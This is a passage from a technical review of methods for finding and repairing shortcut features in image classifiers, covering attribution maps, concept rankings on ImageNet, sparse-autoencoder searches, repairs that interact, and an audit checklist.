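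A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Scores for networks that had learned brightness as a shortcut fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness stopped predicting the class. With four of the five methods, the share of attribution given to lightness followed the brightness of the test image, whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. The fifth method, deconvolution, gave lightness more attribution in both darkened and brightened images, but only for networks that had learned the shortcut.

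An auditor therefore can't treat high attribution on a bright watermark as proof that a network relies on it. The same effect could hide a shortcut, since a dark or low-contrast feature may get little attribution even if the network relies on it.

One way to allow for this is to compare the network with a reference. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model*, use maps from three networks: the one under audit, one trained to predict the suspected shortcut (such as the background of a bird photograph), and one trained for the original task on data in which the shortcut is roughly balanced. They divide each map into a grid and rank the cells, which gives lists $u$, $v$ and $w$ respectively. They then measure how far the first two lists agree beyond what the third can explain:

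$$\rho_{\text{sc}} = \mathrm{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\ r_{v|w}\big)$$

Here $r_{u|w}$ is what remains of $u$ after a linear prediction from $w$. A conspicuous object that attracts attribution in every network should mostly drop out. The team computed this for each image and grouped images with similar patterns. Across five datasets, they found several patterns within a dataset that a single average map would not represent. However, someone has to suspect the shortcut before they can train the other two networks. The ranks also discard how much of the class score each region supplied.

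### Segment Attribution Tables

A shortcut that appears in few images is easy to miss when an auditor checks maps one at a time. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, combine many maps by the names of the things in the images. A segmentation model outlines parts such as eyes, mane or watermark, and the method averages the attribution over the pixels of each part. If $P_i$ is the set of pixels in part $i$, and $A_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, the average is

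$$\text{mean}_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in P_i} A_p}{|P_i|}$$

Here $|P_i|$ is the number of pixels in the part. The method ranks the parts in each image by the size of this average, and a Segment Attribution Table collects the results over many images. The table groups parts by name, so it can reveal a watermark that appears in different corners of different images.

To test this, they placed watermarks in random corners of some zebra photographs and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. They varied the share of zebra photographs with a watermark. The table gave a clear signal once the share reached about 15%, but accuracy on test images with and without watermarks stayed similar until it passed 25%. Above 25%, the watermark's average rank changed only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the gap in accuracy grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. In the extreme case, the network classified every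 watermarked image as a zebra and every other image as a horse.

This suggests that the tables can reveal a shortcut before it visibly changes accuracy. But the accuracy test was lenient. A network that relied only on the watermark got every image in the watermarked test set right, so the horses in that set can't have carried watermarks. Watermarked horses would have lowered the accuracy of a network that used the shortcut, and might have exposed it sooner.

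The team also used a dataset of human actions in which the training images show each action in a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall. They compared a network trained only on these images with one also trained on some images of less typical settings. In the second, less biased network, the person received more attribution, and rock, water and sea generally received less. Even so, the person ranked first in only one of the six cases shown (three actions for each network).

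The tables depend on which parts are named as well as on the maps. In the zebra experiment, Hinns and Martens put "watermark" on the list of parts to look for, so they didn't test whether the method could find it without being given the name. Averaging over pixels also favours small, intense features, so the background in the earlier lamp example would rank far below the lamp. An auditor should therefore also check each part's total attribution, which the tables record. Since conspicuous watermarks attract attribution anyway, a useful control would be a network trained with watermarks on equal shares of zebras and horses.

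### Can people predict what the classifier will do?

An explanation could be accurate and still fail to help anyone. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations helped 1,150 online participants predict a classifier's answers. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers, usually with explanations, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. The utility score is the accuracy of participants who saw explanations divided by that of participants who never did, averaged over the three sessions, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

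One classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Half the images shown were ones it had got wrong, so participants couldn't succeed just by recognising the animal. Another classifier separated two plant families by their leaves, and a third often confused red foxes with kit foxes. Fel later added two concept methods, CRAFT and ACE, to the benchmark:

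| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without location maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

CRAFT was clearly the most useful method for the husky classifier. In the last session, its users correctly predicted 95.5% of the classifier's answers, compared with 84.1% for Grad-CAM users and 62.9% for people without explanations. On leaves, CRAFT led the best maps by only 0.02, too little to mean much when the original study had about 30 people per condition. No method beat the baseline on foxes, and CRAFT's users did little better than chance.

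The unrelated map in the bottom row marked areas that attract the human eye, and it didn't help people on the husky and wolf task. All six attribution methods in the original study scored above 1 on that task, and three were significantly better than no explanation. So these maps gave people some information about the classifier beyond what was conspicuous in the image, at least when the shortcut was a large background.

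Colin and colleagues looked into why the maps failed on foxes. Scores on the deletion test didn't predict which methods helped people, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative. The maps were least useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. A map may highlight the ears of both kinds of fox without showing what about the ears matters. CRAFT is meant to show this, but it didn't help here.

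In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps. Some found benefits, some found no effect and some found harm. In tasks about understanding the AI, the maps usually helped only when the AI's answer was wrong. The choice of attribution method made surprisingly little difference.

### Main feature or secondary feature

Fel's conjecture is about shortcuts that contribute less than another feature, but most of these experiments planted a dominant shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues required the shortcut to override the rest of the image more than 85% of the time. They also scored maps against an ideal that marks only the shortcut, so even a perfectly accurate map would score low if the network used the shortcut as secondary evidence. Cardozo and colleagues trained their networks to rely on the shortcut as much as possible. In the human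 study, the background was the husky classifier's main feature, and the leaf and fox tasks had no planted shortcut.

The watermark in Clark and colleagues' experiment was probably secondary in many images. A network that used only the watermark would have scored 0.80 where it was a shortcut and 0.50 where it was uninformative. The actual networks scored 0.92 and 0.79, so they must have relied heavily on the animals as well. The watermark was still plainly visible on the maps, so maps don't always hide a conspicuous secondary shortcut. Nobody measured how much the watermark contributed to each score compared with the animal.

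Hinns and Martens came closest to varying a shortcut's rank. They trained networks with different shares of watermarked images, and the watermark grew from a minor clue into the only one that mattered. Parts such as the eyes ranked high at different shares. However, they took the ranks from the attribution maps. If a map understates a feature, the feature's rank will be wrong too, so the experiment can't show whether maps hide secondary features.

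None of these experiments varied a shortcut's rank and measured it independently of the maps, so the central claim remains untested here. A direct test would keep the shortcut's influence constant and change the strength of the main feature:

1. Plant a small mark away from the object, and train many networks in which the mark agrees with the label to different degrees. Include controls in which it predicts nothing. Vary how much of the object is visible in training, so that some networks rely on it more than others.
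2. Measure influence without using a map. For each test photograph, make four versions, with and without the mark and with and without the object, and record the margin for each. Using all four also reveals whether either feature can replace the other.
3. Select networks in which the mark changes the margin by the same amount but the object changes it by different amounts.
4. Show the maps to people who don't know about the mark, and count how many name it as something the network uses. Subtract the share who name it for the control networks, where it would be a false alarm.

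Suppose the mark and the object cover equal areas and the map divides the margin between them in proportion to their influence. On a map scaled to its brightest pixel, the mark would look like this (the figures are invented):

| Object's effect on the margin | Mark's effect on the margin | Mark's rank | Mark's brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | first | 100% |
| 6 | 3 | second | 50% |
| 12 | 3 | second | 25% |

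If the conjecture is right, fewer people should find the mark as the object's influence grows, even though the mark always affects the margin by 3 points. If people find it equally often in every row, its rank doesn't hide it. Repeating the test with a dark mark, a faint tint and a mark on the object itself would separate the effect of rank from those of contrast, spread and overlap. Giving other participants a list of concept contributions for the same networks would show whether concepts reveal marks that people miss on the maps.

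## Checking and repairing secondary shortcuts in a real classifier

Researchers who plant a shortcut know which feature an explanation should show, but an auditor of a real classifier has only a ranked list of concepts for each class and must go down it, deciding which ones are a problem.

### Criteria for calling a concept a shortcut

An auditor can start by asking whether the concept is part of the object. This is usually easy to answer, but it doesn't determine whether the classifier should rely on the concept. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) gives the example of a burning match whose flame is so bright that it hides the matchstick. The flame isn't part of the matchstick, but it is good evidence that there is one. A lamp's position, on the other hand, is part of a railway signal, but a network that learned the rule for five-lamp panels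 would misread some three-lamp panels.

It is more important to know whether the correlation will hold where people use the model. The auditor can't determine this from the network or from test images that come from the same source as the training images. The auditor has to know how people collected and prepared the data, for example whether a border comes from how they cropped the photographs.

Finally, the concept has to affect decisions, which the ablation tests described earlier can measure. Removing a shortcut may lower accuracy on ordinary test images because it still predicts the label there, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the concept is legitimate. A better test uses images in which the concept is absent or points to the wrong class.

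The answers might look like this (those for the railway signals are invented):

| Concept | Part of the object? | Will the correlation hold? | Does it affect decisions? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flame, for "matchstick" | No | Probably | Yes | Legitimate context |
| Lamp position, across panel types | Yes | No | Yes | Shortcut |
| Image border | No | No | Yes | Shortcut |
| Sky above the signal | No | No | No | Harmless correlate |

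A harmless correlate could become harmful if a retrained network starts to use it. The judgement also depends on the class, since a feature that responds to flowers is part of the object for "daisy" but not for "monarch butterfly".

### Five features per class in ImageNet

Two studies together examined features beyond the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, covered 232 classes, and Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, added the other 768. Both studies used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to images, which makes its internal features easier to recognise. They treated each of the 2,048 units in the penultimate layer as a feature and ranked the units by their average contribution to the class score.

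For each class, five online workers judged each of the top five features. They saw the images that most activated the feature, heat maps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to strengthen it. They chose whether the feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. If most workers chose either a separate object or the background, the researchers called the feature spurious for that class.

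| Classes | Class–feature pairs | Judged spurious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 232 | 1,160 | 160 | 13.8% |
| Other 768 | 3,840 | 468 | 12.2% |
| All 1,000 | 5,000 | 630 | 12.6% |

The published total is 630, although the two parts add up to 628. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15.

Singla and Feizi found at least 19 spurious features at every rank, and more at ranks four and five than at the first three. These figures imply that 14–22% of the features at ranks four and five were spurious, compared with 8–14% at the first three ranks. An auditor who checked only the top feature of each class would have missed at least three-quarters of the 160 spurious features. Singla and Feizi suggest that a thorough analysis may need to cover more than five features per class. However, they chose the 232 classes for their especially high or low accuracy,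 so the pattern may differ across ImageNet as a whole.

The labels are also uncertain. Workers labeled the third-ranked feature for "Alpine ibex", a mountain goat, as spurious by three votes to two. The two who disagreed thought it showed the animal and not the mountain behind it. In a second study, workers checked whether each feature's heat maps kept highlighting the same thing across many more images. They confirmed this for 96.5% of the features that belonged to the object but only 86.8% of the spurious ones.

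In these studies, "spurious" only means that a feature isn't part of the object. The workers did not judge whether the correlation would hold once the classifier was in use, so the 630 pairs are possible shortcuts and include legitimate context such as the flame.

### Testing the candidates

Singla and Feizi tested whether an ordinary ResNet-50 used these features by adding noise to the parts of the image where they appeared. The network recognised drakes with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious features, such as water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on features of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on one such feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one feature of the object. But Singla and colleagues later showed that a mask for a background feature can also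 cover much of the object, so some of the drop may come from noise on the object.

Wang and colleagues avoided altering the images. They gave every image a score for how strongly the spurious features of its class appeared in it:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}(c)|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}(c)$ is the set of spurious features for class $c$, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation within the class. They then compared accuracy on the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring validation images of each class. All 89 models were less accurate on the low-scoring images, by about 10 to 30 points. The models also tended to do poorly on the same classes, which suggests that the training data matters more than the type of network. The comparison isn't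 fully controlled, because photographs of otters on land and in water may also differ in other ways.

In 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was lower when the spurious features were present. For "car wheel", the drop averaged 54.2 points. A car's body often appears with a wheel, but it is stronger evidence for one of ImageNet's car classes. Some of these errors are labelling problems, because many of the images show two objects but have only one label.

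### Automated searches

Newer methods need less human labelling. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 concepts on CLIP's activations. They applied gradient times input to each concept's activation to estimate how much the concept affects the match between an image and a description. The method flags a concept if it has a large effect but doesn't resemble any label on a list of expected ones, or if its effect in an image is more than three standard deviations above its average for the class.

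The team inspected the flagged concepts by hand and identified more than 220 failures. Some came from ambiguous words, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine. Others came from compound nouns, writing in the image, or visual features that merely accompany a class. The count doesn't show how many failures the search missed. The three-standard-deviation rule has no fixed false-alarm rate. The team justifies the rule by assuming roughly normal scores or a large sample, but a large sample makes averages approximately normal, not individual scores.

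Their study of skin cancer shows that a concept can be harmful even if it contributes little to the output. They trained a classifier on the output of a version of CLIP for skin images. Two concepts for a red or pink tint accounted for only 4.9% and 2.8% of the output on average. Yet when the team added red to the images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had learned to treat red as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. Adding red may have affected other concepts too, but the result suggests that it is risky to ignore every concept below, say, 20% of the score.

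Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, look for possible shortcuts in the dataset instead of the classifier. They use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in CLIP's activations, then hide each concept's region, or everything except that region, and measure how well the image still matches its class:

$$N = \operatorname{avg}\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x \text{ without } c)}, \qquad S = \operatorname{avg}\frac{P(y \mid x \text{ showing only } c)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

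$P$ is CLIP's match between image $x$ and class $y$. $N$ measures how necessary concept $c$ is, and $S$ measures how close it is to being sufficient. Concepts with an unusually high average of $N$ and $S$ become "target" concepts, such as a turtle's shell, and the rest are "context". A context concept becomes a "bias" concept if its average activation in the class is more than one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and 15% are underwater.

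The concepts predicted labelled attributes fairly well. Their F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.72 out of a possible 1, ranging from 0.83 for objects to 0.55 for emotions. In tests with known biases, Choi and Lim retrieved the ten images that most strongly showed each suspected bias. All ten were correct on two simple datasets, but only 73–74% were on a harder one. These figures measure false alarms and don't include biases the method missed.

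ImageNet and two other datasets had an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class, but this number depends on the threshold. Because the threshold is relative, it can flag the most common background even in a reasonably varied class. The method can also miss a bias that CLIP shares. If CLIP relies on beaches to recognise turtles, the beach will look necessary and may be classed as a target concept. An auditor can use the list to decide what to test, but still has to check whether the classifier uses each concept.

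### Repairing a known shortcut

A simple repair is to retrain only the final layer on images that lack the shortcut. Wang and colleagues did this with the 100 lowest-scoring training images from each of the 357 classes. This reduced the accuracy gap between images with and without the spurious features to below 5 points, but lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, April 2026) presents another option, which mutes the concepts associated with a shortcut and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the penultimate layer, then uses a small set of labelled images to measure how closely each concept's activation follows the presence of the shortcut. It sets the top 1% of concepts to zero for every image. The labelled images are balanced, so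 a concept for the object itself shouldn't correlate with the shortcut.

They tested this on skin lesions, where coloured bandages appeared in half of the benign images but only 0.5% of the malignant ones, and on birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as malignant lesions with bandages, when the team had 25 labelled images per group:

| Images and network | Original | Concepts muted | Final layer retrained |
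|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| Birds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

Muting helped in every case, and average accuracy rose too. Retraining did better than muting for AlexNet, an older network, on the birds and, with 200 labelled images per group, on the lesions (66.1% compared with 58.9%). Each test group had only 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

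Each benchmark has one known shortcut, and the researchers had labels for it. The results therefore don't show what happens when a network has a second shortcut that nobody has labelled.

### The Whac-A-Mole problem

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a dataset to study this situation. A network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image also has a city or country background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time.

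One repair, subsampling, discards training images until every group is the same size. The table shows accuracy, calculated from the published gaps, when the researchers balanced one shortcut or both:

| Repair | Typical mix of images | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background balanced | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
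| Object balanced | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Both balanced | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Without a repair, each shortcut looks fairly minor by itself because the classifier can rely on the other. Accuracy collapses only when neither the object nor the background matches the car. Balancing the object fixes the problem with unusual objects but lowers accuracy on unusual backgrounds from 82.3% to 32.9%. The repair would therefore look successful if only the object shortcut were checked. Balancing both avoids this trade-off but leaves only about 1% of the training images, which may explain the low accuracy.

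The last row shows the team's own method. It trains a separate final layer for each type of edited image, such as images with swapped backgrounds, and another classifier decides how much weight each layer gets. The method did well on both shortcuts, but using it requires knowing the shortcuts beforehand.

The team found similar effects on ImageNet, where networks had learned to associate Chinese watermarks with cardboard boxes. Reducing reliance on texture increased the effect of a watermark on accuracy for the "carton" class from 30 to 36 points. This evidence is weaker than that from the car experiment, because the class has only 50 validation images and the 6-point increase represents just three of them.

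### Why a repair can make some images worse

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit others, and that tests usually check only the known ones. How several shortcuts interact remained an open question in *MiMu* (2025), a repair method for transformers. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation based on a simple linear model, in which the object and each shortcut add to the margin or subtract from it. Suppose the object contributes 2, the background 3 and a watermark 2 (the figures are invented):

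| Evidence in the image | No repair | Watermark repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts point to the right class | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the background points to the wrong class | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Only the watermark points to the wrong class | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Both point to the wrong class | −3 | −1 | 2 |

After the watermark repair, the network gets the second group wrong, although it relies on the background no more than before. This happens because the watermark had been offsetting the misleading background. The worst margin still improves, from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, repairing more shortcuts never lowers the accuracy of the worst group, though other groups can get worse.

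The car results fit this account. After the researchers balanced the object, accuracy with an unusual background was about the same whether or not the object matched (32.9% and 30.7%), as in the second and fourth rows of the example. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean the network came to rely more on the background.

Alavi also tested the prediction on photographs of birds with two planted shortcuts, a background and a watermark. To repair the network, Alavi trained it on images in which one or both shortcuts varied at random. Repairing only the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Repairing only the watermark lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with only the background repaired, 85.8% with only the watermark repaired, and 98.2% with both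 repaired.

Another experiment shows why an auditor should measure margins. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learned eight planted shortcuts. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the network's answer because the others outweighed it, so a test that counted changed answers found none of them in three of five runs. A test based on the margin found all eight in every run.

Alavi's procedure repeats the search after each repair, until no edit shifts the margin more than irrelevant edits such as flipping the image. In one run on the bird photographs, an automated version detected the watermark only in the second round, after it had repaired the background. This is the best reason to repeat the whole audit, including the ranking of concepts, after every repair. A shortcut that looked minor may become visible, or start to cause errors, once a stronger one is gone.

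The repairs depend on good edits. When 5% of the edited bird images showed the wrong kind of bird for their label, accuracy on the worst group after the background repair fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Repairs that used edits from image-generating models were also much weaker than those that used exact edits (78.9% compared with 98.2%), mainly because many of the models' edits didn't change the shortcut.

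### How far down the ranking to look

In Alavi's model, the classifier gets every group right once the object's contribution exceeds the combined contributions of the remaining shortcuts. This suggests that an auditor of the penultimate layer can stop once the contributions judged legitimate exceed the total size of the unexamined ones. Suppose the legitimate concepts add 4.0 to the margin, and the sizes of all unexamined contributions, including the dictionary's remainder, total 1.5. Even if every unexamined concept turned against the predicted class with the same strength, the margin would still be 2.5. If the unexamined contributions totalled 5.0, the auditor should keep examining concepts.

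A network with thousands of weak features may never meet this condition. If it doesn't, the auditor has to stop at some point and report how much of the margin remains unexplained.

### An audit checklist

1. Rank the concepts for each class by their contribution to the class score and to the margin over its main rivals. Repeat this with more than one dictionary.
2. Work down the list until the legitimate concepts outweigh everything unexamined, or record where the search stopped.
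3. For each concept and class, ask whether the concept is part of the object, whether the correlation will hold in use, and whether it affects decisions. Have several people judge, and record disagreements.
4. Test suspected shortcuts on images in which they are absent or point to the wrong class. Test them together as well as separately, and measure the margin.
5. After a repair, check accuracy for every combination of known shortcuts, including combinations that are rare in the training data.
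6. Rank the repaired classifier's concepts again and return to step 2. Stop when a full round finds no new shortcut.

The audit report should state:

- which version of the classifier, layer, dictionary and images the auditor used;
- the judgement on each concept, with the reason for expecting its correlation to hold or fail;
- the results for each group of images, with the number of images in the group;
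- every repair, and which groups it made worse;
- which kinds of feature the methods could not detect, such as an overall tint if the auditor used only maps;
- how many concepts the auditor examined for each class, and how much of the score and margin they cover.

For example, the last item might read: "We examined only the 20 largest concepts for each of the six signal classes. On average, they account for 85% of the class score and 70% of the margin over the closest competing class."
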